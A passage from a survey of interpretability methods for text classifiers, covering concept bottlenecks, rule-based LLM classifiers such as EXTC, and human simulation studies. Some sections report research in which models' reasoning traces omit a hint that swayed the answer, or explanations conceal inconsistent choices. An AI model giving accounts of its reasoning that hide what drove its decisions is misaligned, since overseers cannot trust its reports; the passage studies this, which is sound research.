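f-CBM does well on a measure it was trained to minimise, which is unsurprising. Its low inter-concept leakage is better evidence because training did not target it. A larger problem is that machines produced the "correct" scores for these datasets. If a machine misses half of the complaints about service and the classifier detects all of them, the extra information counts as leakage. Leakage can also go undetected. If someone used CB-LLM's corrected targets as the correct scores, a unit that copied them perfectly would show no leakage, even though those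 targets already contain the label.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model isn't using its concepts. In a comparison of image classifiers, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in a design called ECBM, and attributes this to ECBM predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) accordingly treats any path that bypasses the concepts as a separate source of leakage.

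### Correcting a score and watching the label

The classifier computes its label from the concept scores, so a person can change a score and see how the prediction changes. This is called *concept intervention*. Suppose the waiter in the lobster review was in fact attentive, and the classifier confused him with one the reviewer met elsewhere. Changing the service score from −1 to +1 raises the total from −0.5 to 2.5, and the label becomes positive. The intervention connects model-level and prediction-level interpretability because it applies a weight that supposedly holds for all reviews to a corrected score in one of them.

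The change of 3.0 is just 1.5 × 2, and it would occur even if the score had nothing to do with service. A flipped label therefore shows that the score affects the prediction, but not that it measures service. A better test is whether correcting the scores makes the labels more accurate. The review from the customer who hated the atmosphere got −0.8 for service, but the correct score is 0 because the review doesn't mention service. Entering 0 raises the total from −0.2 to 1.0 and turns a correct label into a wrong one. If corrections make a classifier less accurate, its scores were probably measuring something other than the concepts they were named for.

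Moreau and colleagues ran this test on news articles with photographs, replacing one concept after another with its correct value. Only f-CBM improved consistently as they corrected more concepts. CT-CBM became less accurate, and the design adapted from CB-LLM hardly changed. The bottleneck whose final layer was trained on correct scores improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. The ranking largely matches the leakage figures, but both depend on the same machine-made scores.

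Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues intervened on CB-LLM differently, by removing a concept from every prediction at once. When they switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these (79%) described something as overpriced, which is reasonable evidence that the unit responds to prices. The judge did not find the concept in the other 564. It may have missed it, or the unit may have been responding to general dissatisfaction, as the correction step would encourage. It would help to know how often the judge finds "overpriced" in negative reviews that did not change.

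A person correcting the scores first has to find the wrong one. *Chat-CBM* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes this as impractical for bottlenecks with hundreds or thousands of concepts. It has a language model choose which concepts to edit, and accuracy rises within a few edits. But the language model also sees the correct label and can pick edits that lead to it, so the gain is weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Some designs are also increasing the number of scores. For example, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a text classifier, displays concept summaries from several layers of the network instead of only the last.

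An intervention also changes one score while holding the rest fixed, but a real change to the review might change several. If we rewrote the sentence about the waiter, the scores for food and value might change too. Correcting a score by hand tests only the final layer, while rewriting the text and scoring it again would also test the part of the classifier that computes the scores.

### Topics that the classifier learns by itself

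Some classifiers learn their own topics instead of relying on names chosen in advance. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) introduces one called HINT, which needs only documents and their labels. For each sentence, HINT computes a *context* vector, which captures what matters for the label, and a *topic* vector, which captures what the sentence is about, whatever the label. It then links all the sentences in a document, with stronger links between those on similar topics. Information passes along these links, and the network combines the resulting sentence vectors into a single document vector, which it uses to predict the label.

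For a six-sentence film review, HINT's explanation marks one sentence as negative about the acting and another as negative about an inconsistent plot. It then groups the sentences by topic and shows each group as a word cloud, with larger clouds for more important topics. A list of sentiment words would not show what the reviewer disliked, because words such as "actor" and "plot" are not themselves negative.

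Topics in HINT are connected to the label less directly than concepts in a bottleneck are. They are part of the computation because they affect which sentences influence each other, but the evidence for the label is in the context vectors, which do not pass through any named score. The topic "plot" also has no fixed weight, and it can count against one film and in favour of another, depending on what the sentences say. HINT's topics recur across documents, which gives readers a model-level vocabulary, but readers would still need to run the network to find out how a new sentence about the plot affects the label.

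Yan and colleagues report that HINT is about as accurate as leading text classifiers on three datasets. They also report that its explanations were more faithful than those of word-level methods and that people understood them better. Human ratings can support the claim about understanding, but not the one about faithfulness. HINT's highlighted words come from attention weights, and Yan and colleagues describe the dispute over whether such weights explain anything. One study they cite found different attention weights that led to the same predictions, and another trained classifiers to have misleading weights. A third argued that findings like the first do not rule out attention as an explanation.

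*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020) also relies on attention but builds its model-level explanation from many predictions. It gathers the words that get high attention weights across a whole collection of documents and groups them into concepts. For example, "Olympic Games" could be a concept that identifies sports articles.

Such a list can be right on average but fail for a whole group of texts. An entry that links "Olympic" to "sport" would be wrong about every article on Olympic sponsorship that the classifier labels "business". As with the weighted spans, a high attention weight doesn't show which label the word supported. Deleting the entry from the list would not change any prediction, whereas deleting "overpriced" from CB-LLM changed thousands.

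## Language models with a written rulebook: global rules and reasoning on each text

A written rule pairs a condition with a label, so it can describe both what a sentence is about and which label it favours, whereas a topic such as "plot" describes only the first. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents EXTC, a classifier built around a short rulebook that serves as its model-level explanation. For each text, EXTC also generates a *reasoning trace*, a few sentences of argument followed by the label, as the prediction-level explanation.

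They tested it on three tasks with long texts. The first is to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. The second is to predict from reviewers' comments whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. The third is to predict from a hospital's discharge summary whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

### Rules that stand alone

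The rulebook is a *decision set*, an unordered collection of rules. Each rule has one label, and for a given text it either fires, which proposes that label, or abstains. The labels have a fixed order of priority, with a default label at the bottom:

f(x) = the highest-priority label among R₁(x), …, R_K(x)

Here Rⱼ(x) is the label of rule j if that rule fires and the default label if it abstains. The default for readmission is "not readmitted", so any rule that fires is a sufficient reason for the label "readmitted", whatever the other rules do. Explaining "not readmitted" is harder because that label requires all four rules in the rulebook to abstain.

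In a decision list, "else" links the rules, so the tenth rule applies only if the first nine do not, and people have to read those nine to understand it. Each rule in a decision set includes its own exceptions, so people can read and edit it independently of the other rules.

One of the four readmission rules concerns cancer and transplants. It fires if the patient leaves hospital with serious, ongoing disease, especially if the cancer is progressing, the patient has recently had chemotherapy, or unresolved symptoms need very close follow-up. It has five exceptions. For example, it should abstain if the cancer is stable and treatment is complete or only for maintenance, or if the patient came in for scheduled chemotherapy and tolerated it well.

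Zhou and colleagues illustrate the rule with a patient who had spots on the liver that might be cancer. Doctors took a biopsy and discharged the patient in stable condition, with an oncology appointment in ten days. A language model without the rulebook predicted readmission, and its stated reasons were the pending biopsy and the likely need for chemotherapy. EXTC correctly predicted no readmission. The reasons in its trace were that the patient had no sign of active cancer and was not undergoing intensive treatment.

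They say that EXTC applied an exception for patients who have not started treatment. But the full rule has no exception in those words, and one could equally say that the rule never applied, because nobody had diagnosed cancer. Both readings give the same label, so the label can't show which one EXTC followed, or whether it followed the rule at all.

The rule also leaves a lot to the language model's judgement. It counts "very close follow-up" towards readmission and "routine outpatient monitoring" against it, and the model has to decide which phrase describes an appointment in ten days. Concepts scored by a language model present the same difficulty, because a reader can interpret the weights but not the scores.

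Even a rule's name can be misleading. One rule for conference papers is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", but it assigns the label "reject" when it fires. Zhou and colleagues explain that the title, which a language model wrote, describes the rule's exceptions.

### Searching for a rulebook

The search starts with no rules and uses three language-model roles. A classifier applies the rules, a second model diagnoses its errors, and a third writes or revises rules. In each of six rounds, the system looks for two kinds of error in a batch of 30 training texts:

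- If a rule fires on a text with a different label, the system adds an exception and keeps the revised rule as a new candidate.
- If no rule fires and the default label is wrong, the system writes a new rule to cover the missed pattern.

All candidates stay in a pool. After each round, the system chooses at most eight rules that maximise

macro-F1 − λ · (number of rules) / (number of validation texts)

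where macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the labels. With λ = 1 and 400 validation texts, each additional rule costs 0.0025, so a rule that raises macro-F1 by less than that is not worth adding. The final rulebooks have five rules for contracts, two for conference papers and four for readmissions.

The search is practical because the classifier checks each rule independently of the others. It checks each rule once on each validation text, and the system stores the result. With 30 candidate rules and 400 validation texts, this takes 12,000 calls to the language model. The system can then score any of the roughly 8.7 million possible sets of up to eight rules from the stored results, without another call. It tries only some of these sets, building them one rule at a time and keeping the 15 best at each step.

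With gpt-4.1-mini as the classifier, the rulebook raised macro-F1 on all three tasks compared with the same model without rules. The gain was largest for readmissions, from 0.517 to 0.597. With Qwen3-4B, the much smaller model that EXTC finally uses, the search helped only on readmissions (0.517 to 0.561). Macro-F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.640 on contracts and from 0.707 to 0.681 on conference papers.

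### Training a model that never reads the rules

To reduce the computation needed for classification, Zhou and colleagues use gpt-4.1-mini as a teacher and train a smaller student model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate it. The teacher receives the whole rulebook with each training text and generates reasoning and a label. Its prompt describes the rulebook as internal guidance and prohibits naming any rule in the reasoning. The system samples up to four answers and keeps the first one with the correct label. The student then learns to produce that reasoning and label from the text alone.

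This filter checks the label but not the argument. If the teacher gets a text wrong three times and right on the fourth try, the student learns only the fourth argument, which may not be typical of how the teacher treats such texts. If all four answers are wrong, the text is "hard" and the student doesn't train on it at this stage.

Reinforcement learning then takes the student beyond the rulebook. For each text, the student generates eight traces with labels. A correct label earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

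Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

If six of the eight labels are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct label then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight labels are the same, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that text. At the start of this stage, the student gave both correct and wrong labels for only 21.9% of the conference papers.

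The system therefore samples six times as many texts as it needs, discards those with unanimous outcomes and balances the labels. Discarding the unanimous texts made training reach peak performance three to five times faster. Without balancing, the student predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%.

The reward depends only on the label. A small penalty discourages the student from drifting far from its earlier behaviour, but nothing rewards a trace for following the rules or for describing how the student chose the label.

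### Whether the rulebook describes the student

The first stage uses the rulebook to compute each label. If someone deletes the cancer rule, the label changes to "not readmitted" for every patient for whom only that rule fires. The rules constrain the teacher less, because it receives them all at once and can give a label that none of them supports. The student doesn't take the rulebook as input, so deleting a rule after training changes none of its labels.

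The rulebook has a lasting influence through training. When Zhou and colleagues repeated distillation and reinforcement learning with a teacher that had no rulebook, final macro-F1 fell from 0.652 to 0.607 on readmissions and by less than 0.01 on the other two tasks. So the rulebook can improve the student, but this doesn't establish which rules the student follows.

Zhou and colleagues report that the student still follows the rules even though its prompt no longer includes them. They take this as evidence that the student has internalised the rules and kept them through reinforcement learning.

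Labels that match the rulebook's would be weak evidence of this, because two classifiers that have learned the same task will agree on many texts anyway, as with SelfExplain's layers. A comparison with a student trained without the rulebook would be more informative, because that student would have learned the same task but not the rules.

Disagreements may also be concentrated among the patients the student flags for readmission, and high overall agreement would hide this. Even when the labels agree, the student may have predicted "not readmitted" for a reason that is not in the rulebook.

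Reinforcement learning makes this mismatch hard to avoid. The student can only become more accurate than the rulebook by labeling some texts differently, so the rulebook doesn't accurately describe how the student classifies those texts.

Zhou and colleagues try to put what the student learns back into the rules. They take hard texts that the teacher got wrong and the student got right, and a language model groups the student's traces by style of reasoning. For each group, the language model compares the teacher's and student's arguments and proposes a rule. The system then removes duplicates and selects the rules that work best on hard validation texts, again using the composition formula.

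The new rules were tested on texts that the teacher had got wrong in all four attempts with the existing rulebook: 235 for contracts, 195 for conference papers and 108 for readmissions. On all three tasks, the teacher did better with the new rules than with no rules. On readmissions, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, rose from 0.437 to 0.505. Guessing would give 0.5, so the new rules recovered little of what the student had learned about these patients.

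The selection also keeps rules that predict the *true* label rather than the student's label, which is a different aim from explaining the student. If the student wrongly treats every mention of a catheter as a sign of readmission, a rule stating this would describe the student well, but the selection would choose a more accurate rule instead.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits rules to a fine-tuned language model's own decisions. The method reads variables from the model's internal activations, names them with words from the model's vocabulary, and learns rules over them that apply to all inputs. On six two-label tasks, rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%.

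These figures measure how well a model-level explanation agrees with the classifier it describes, which is what they should measure. But most of the information in the variables goes beyond matching literal words, so a variable can be active in a text that doesn't contain its name, and readers still have to trust that the name fits.

Another option is to compute the prediction directly from the rules. *RLIE* (2025) has a language model write rules in plain language and combines them by logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight. In its experiments, using the weighted sum directly was the most reliable approach, while putting the rules and weights back into a language model's prompt gave mixed or worse results. EXTC's first stage also has the advantage of combining rules explicitly, but it requires a call to a larger model for every rule and has a lower macro-F1 than the student.

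### What the explanation scores measure

The table shows macro-F1 on all three tasks and two explanation scores for readmissions. The judge score runs from 1 to 5, and the entailment score from 0 to 1. "Labels only" is Qwen3-4B with an ordinary output layer. Its explanations are the stretches of text that a post-hoc method marked as most influential.

| Classifier | Contracts | Papers | Readmissions | Judge score | Entailment score |
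|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini without rules | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 | 3.58 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 | 3.65 | 0.178 |
| Labels only | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 | 3.36 | 0.051 |
| Student after distillation | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 | 4.29 | 0.057 |
| Full EXTC | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 | 4.31 | 0.057 |

EXTC beats the labels-only classifier in macro-F1 by only 0.022 on readmissions and 0.004 on contracts, and the two tie on conference papers. Each fine-tuned model was trained with a single random seed, so a rerun might change the ranking.

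Both explanation scores compare the explanation with outside evidence. For contracts, the evidence is the passage that people marked as supporting the correct label. For conference papers, it is the summary that accompanied the final decision, and for readmissions, it is a structured summary of known risk factors, such as other illnesses and recent hospital stays. A fact-checking model estimates how likely the evidence is to support each sentence of the explanation, and the average is the entailment score. For the other score, another language model acts as a judge and rates how directly the explanation ties its conclusion to specific evidence.

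Neither score takes into account how the classifier reached its label. Suppose the student predicted no readmission for the liver patient only because the summary described the patient as able to walk. Its trace about treatment would get the same scores as if the prediction had depended on treatment. Conversely, if a classifier wrongly treats every pending biopsy as a sign of readmission and gives that as its reason, its explanation is faithful but might score poorly. The scores therefore measure whether an explanation is correct and well supported.

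They also tend to favor accurate classifiers. Zhou and colleagues describe the evidence as nearly enough to determine the label, so an argument for the right label will usually fit it better than an argument for the wrong one. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), which also evaluates explanations against external evidence, found systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, even with a small outside model.

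On readmissions, the judge score rises from 3.65 to 4.31 between the rulebook stage and the full system, while the entailment score falls from 0.178 to 0.057. Nearly all of both changes occurs during distillation, and reinforcement learning does not change the entailment score.

The entailment score is averaged over sentences, so it depends on how an explanation is written. If an explanation consists of one sentence with a support probability of 0.8, adding three true sentences about details missing from the evidence could lower its score to 0.2. A pending biopsy could be one such detail, since the risk-factor summary has no obvious place for it. The score also depends on the mix of predicted labels. The student that predicted readmission for only 6% of patients scored 0.080, higher than the full system, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its mostly negative predictions being easier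 to support.

The judge's instructions give fragmented text the lowest rating, which puts the labels-only classifier at a disadvantage because its explanations are fragments by construction. Those fragments may still describe that classifier more faithfully than the student's fluent argument describes the student.

In one variant of EXTC, the student earns an extra reward for "faithfulness", by which Zhou and colleagues mean that the input text supports the trace's claims. A trace can describe the patient accurately without describing how the model chose the label. The extra reward mainly raised the judge score, with no clear gain in macro-F1.

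### The trace as computation

There is a good argument that a reasoning trace is on the computation path. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Because the student writes its reasoning before the label,

p(trace, label | text) = p(trace | text) · p(label | text, trace)

Changing the trace can change the label, unlike changing the phrases SelfExplain retrieves. But the second factor also includes the text, so the student can use the whole discharge summary when it produces the label and need not rely on the trace. The predictor in a rationale model receives only the rationale, so it cannot use the rest of the text.

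*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes *causal faithfulness*, where the prediction depends on the trace, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the trace reflects how the model decided. A trace can have either without the other. For example, if the liver patient's trace ended "so the risk of readmission is high" and the label changed to match, the trace would clearly affect the prediction. But the student might simply be copying that conclusion, and the reasons before it might have no effect on the label.

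In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both properties on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model's answer before and after it generated a trace. Models that had learned from a stronger model's traces changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for models tuned to follow instructions and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. A trace that leaves the answer unchanged may justify a choice already made, but the model may also have considered alternatives and returned to its first answer.

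They therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the trace. In the models trained on another model's traces, this probability often rose sharply near the end, which they interpret as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. The same pattern would appear if the last step stated the answer. In instruction-tuned models, the probability usually stayed flat, except on difficult science questions.

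To test whether traces reveal what influenced the answer, they added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In some of the models trained on another model's traces, the probability of the suggested answer rose over the course of a trace that never acknowledged the hint, so the trace influenced the answer but omitted the reason for it. In models trained by reinforcement learning, the probability was often high from the start even when the trace acknowledged the hint, so the trace had little influence on the answer.

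EXTC's student learned from another model's traces and then went through reinforcement learning, so these results don't show which group it resembles. The labels-only classifier gives a reason to doubt that the student's labels depend on its traces. It starts from the same Qwen3-4B model and nearly matches EXTC on contracts and papers without generating any reasoning, so that level of accuracy doesn't require a trace. Asking the student for a label before it writes the trace would show more directly how often the trace changes the label.

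Fine-tuning may create decisions that a model can't describe. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify texts by known rules, such as whether a text contains a digit, and found that the model was poor at stating those rules. One suggested cause, which the paper did not test, is that fine-tuning only adds a linear classifier on top of the network's final activations, and the model has no way to put that classifier into words.

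More recent models do better than this might suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on two-label tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether an employee will leave. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and paired each with a similar real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer on the second record. They always saw its answer on the first, and made their predictions both with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

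gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. Results were similar when the predictors were given reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

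A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. This is encouraging for reasoning traces in general, but it is a reason for caution with EXTC because its student learned to write traces by copying those of gpt-4.1-mini.

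Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again, and a reader could not detect the inconsistency from either explanation alone. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

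These tests assume that a model decides about a given text in only one way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. EXTC's student has the first problem whenever its eight attempts at one text include both labels. A single trace can then at best explain one of those attempts, and a reader would need several traces to see how consistently the student gives the same label.

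Training can target faithfulness directly. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a post-hoc method to find influential words in three classification tasks, built one-word explanations from them, and trained models on these explanations. Faithfulness improved on every task and in all three styles of explanation, and the improvement showed signs of extending to longer explanations and new tasks. The training examples are only as faithful as the method that selected the words, but they at least depend on what influenced the model's prediction. EXTC's reward, by contrast, would be the same for any argument that ended in the correct label.

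## Which level helps people predict what a classifier will do

Doi and colleagues' one-word explanations reflect what influenced a model's output, but a reader may still be unable to use them to predict what the model will do next. Simulation tests measure this ability directly by having people predict a classifier's outputs.

### Predicting a new text and predicting an edit

In forward simulation, someone who has learned that "broke" and "Avoid" led the classifier to label the lamp review negative might have to predict the label of a new review, "The shade arrived cracked, but the seller replaced it the same day." In counterfactual simulation, they can still see the lamp review, its label and its explanation, and they predict the label of an edited version in which the hinge "squeaked". Forward simulation requires knowledge that carries over to other texts, which a model-level explanation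 should provide. A prediction-level explanation might be enough for counterfactual simulation, where people need to know how the classifier behaves on edited versions of one text.

An explanation of the test item itself can give away the answer. Researchers call this label leakage, which is a different problem from leakage in concept bottlenecks. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in one about whether one sentence follows from another. A correct prediction is hard to interpret when the explanation leaks the answer, though leaking doesn't make the explanation bad.

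The paper's remedy is to check whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the output, and to treat the items where it is as a separate group. Let aᵢ be 1 if the prediction for item i is right with the text and the explanation, and bᵢ be 1 if it is right with the text alone. The adjusted score is

LAS = ½ (average of aᵢ − bᵢ over leaking items + average of aᵢ − bᵢ over the rest)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and explanations raise accuracy by 25 percentage points on those items and by 5 on the other 20. The plain average gain is 21 points. The adjusted gain, which gives the two groups equal weight, is 15 points. Leaking items still have half the weight in the adjusted score, so withholding the explanation is safer.

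Some recent tests provide explanations of the test items as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to stand in for people and gives it these explanations, on the grounds that highlighted words add no information to the text. But the choice of which words to highlight can add information, as it did in some rationale models.

Participants can also succeed by judging the text and ignoring the classifier. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested people on texts that the classifiers labelled with 80% to 90% accuracy, so anyone who labelled every text correctly would predict 80% to 90% of the outputs. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces this strategy's score to 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the output, so repeating the classifier's original output also scores 50%.

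### Explanations of single outputs and predictions about new texts

Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with trained undergraduates and analysed 2,166 responses. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the original examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new examples. One dataset contained film-review sentences and the other contained personal records, which the classifier sorted by whether the person earned more than $50,000.

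Each test used one explanation method. Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tried a prototype classifier, a "decision boundary" method that edits the input step by step until the label flips, and a composite of all four. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for forward and counterfactual tests combined. Before participants saw explanations, their accuracy averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on income.

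| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype classifier | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped with text, although the intervals are wide enough to include gains of ten points. LIME did better on income records, probably because they all have the same few fields, so what people learn from one applies to the next, whereas two film reviews may have hardly any words in common.

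When Hase and Bansal combined the datasets and separated the two tests, the prototype classifier improved people's counterfactual predictions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points but changed their forward predictions by −2.6 ± 9.6. This fits the idea that an explanation of one output helps mainly near that output. But the result is fragile, because ten independent comparisons of useless explanations would produce at least one result this significant (p < 0.05) about 40% of the time.

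One edited sentence shows how such an explanation can help. The classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME gave most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit left unchanged. With LIME or prototype explanations, participants correctly predicted in five of six cases that the label would stay positive, up from three of six. For another sentence, Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive label. The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for a prediction.

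All five methods explain single outputs. Participants with prototype explanations saw the closest prototype for each sentence, not a list of the classifier's 80 prototypes for film reviews. So the study doesn't show whether a model-level explanation would have worked better in the forward test, where participants complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned from the examples.

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) made it easier for participants to apply what they learned to new texts by pairing documents with similar explanations. Participants predicted the detectors' outputs best with SHAP, but LIME made their predictions worse. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity with the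 task. Hase and Bansal's design has the same weakness.

Das and colleagues tested ProtoTEx's explanations on crowd workers, who predicted whether the classifier would label a sentence as propaganda. For each test sentence, the workers saw five training sentences representing the most influential prototypes, or five random ones. They were right 50% of the time with the prototype sentences and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference. As in SelfExplain's small prediction test, the prototypes came from the explanation of the test sentence itself, so they could have leaked the label.

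The difference may also have little to do with knowledge of the classifier, because the prototypes apparently made workers more willing to answer but not more accurate when they did. Workers could say they had no idea, which counted as wrong, and they did so for 8% of the sentences with prototypes and 23.3% with random examples. When they predicted a label, about 54% of their answers were right with prototypes (50/92) and 56% with random examples (43.3/76.7).

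### Editing a review until the classifier changes its label

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, came closer to comparing the two levels. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People label about 60% of such reviews correctly, while BERT labeled 89.8% correctly and a linear word classifier 87.8%. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident. They could paraphrase but not change what the review reported about the stay, and they saw the new confidence after each edit.

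Participants saw explanations in 20 training rounds but not in the 10 test rounds, which alternated with the training so that participants had less to remember. For BERT, one group saw LIME weights as highlights. Another saw integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. A third group saw the weights of a linear classifier trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews, on which it matched BERT's label 88.2% of the time. The last group saw those weights and a list of *cue words*, the 20 words with the largest weights for each label.

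| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's label | Fall in BERT's confidence in test rounds | Estimated effect on that fall, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | – |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | −2.9 [−8.6, 2.8] |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | +1.0 [−4.6, 6.6] |
| Weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | +5.0 [−0.7, 10.7] |
| The same weights and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | +14.3 [8.7, 19.9] |

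Only the combination of weights and cue words had a clear effect in the test rounds, and only on editing. Participants who had seen it flipped BERT's label for 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for those without explanations. The weights alone may have helped, but the interval for their effect includes zero. No explanation significantly improved guesses of BERT's label. The study shows that people can learn how to change BERT's label from a linear imitation of it, but not that they can learn to predict the label this way.

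Guessing a label requires combining the evidence from every word in the review, whereas a successful edit may require knowing about only one or two. Arora and colleagues cite a study of property valuations in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Even for their own linear classifier, highlighting its exact weights improved guesses by only 2.3 points [−2.1, 6.7]. In the test rounds, it helped people's edits lower the classifier's confidence by a further 2.9 points [−0.2, 6.0]. The paper reports this effect as significant at the 5% level in its text but only at the 10% level in its table. A linear classifier's weights explain it completely, but people who see them a few at a time evidently don't learn to use them that way.

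The results for the cue words favour model-level explanations, but the cue words differ from the other explanations in format as well as level. A list of 40 words is probably easier to remember than highlights spread over 20 reviews. A list of the words that LIME ranked highest across many reviews would have been a useful comparison, but no group received one.

The highlighted linear weights are a closer comparison for LIME because both look the same on the screen. A word's linear weight is the same in every review, but its LIME weight can change. In the test rounds, participants who had seen the linear weights lowered BERT's confidence by 14.9 points, and those who had seen LIME lowered it by 6.1. This difference is suggestive at best, because Arora and colleagues tested each group only against the group without explanations. In 67% of the reviews, the first word the LIME participants replaced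 was among the top fifth of highlighted words, so they had not ignored the explanations.

Integrated gradients helped people edit the explained review while they could still see the explanation, increasing the fall in confidence by 6.7 points [0.7, 12.6]. The benefit disappeared in the test rounds. So a prediction-level explanation can help someone change one output without helping them work out what to change in the next review.

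### Judging one text with the classifier's help

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same hotel reviews but asked people to judge whether each review was genuine, not to predict the classifier's output. Its three preregistered experiments had 480 participants each.

The first experiment tested tutorials based on a linear classifier. Some participants read general guidelines, for example that fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel. Others studied ten reviews with highlighted words. All participants then judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was around 60% after every tutorial. Only the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no training, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Model-level and prediction-level explanations therefore had similar effects here.

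Explanations of the individual review helped more. In the second experiment, everyone completed a tutorial. Highlighting words associated with genuine reviews in one colour and words associated with fake reviews in another raised people's accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Highlights in a single colour did not help significantly. The two colours nearly reveal the classifier's label, since a reader can compare the amount of each. This probably explains why also showing the label made no significant further difference. Revealing the label is not a flaw here, because the aim is to judge the review, but people may have done better simply by following the classifier.

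Das and colleagues' results show the risk that explanations will mislead people when the classifier is wrong. Crowd workers recognised propaganda in 59% of cases without help. With ProtoTEx's label and explanation, they were right in 84% of cases when the classifier was right, but in only 26% when it was wrong. With the explanation alone, their accuracy on the classifier's mistakes was 38%. If the explanation's prototypes had helped people notice mistakes, we would expect that figure to be above 59%.

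The benefit also depends on what people can already do. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable, but few know which words are more common in fake ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations reliably improved decisions about deceptive text, but that most types gave participants little useful information for judging sentiment beyond what they already used.

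When people judge a single text, the evidence therefore favours showing them a prediction-level explanation alongside it, provided that the classifier is accurate. The explanation need not come from the most accurate classifier. In the third experiment by Lai and colleagues, BERT was right 90.9% of the time and the linear classifier 86.3%, but people judged reviews better with highlights from the linear classifier than with LIME highlights for BERT. Attention highlights for BERT helped least. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that people learned most about editing from linear weights.

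### Finding an error that affects many texts

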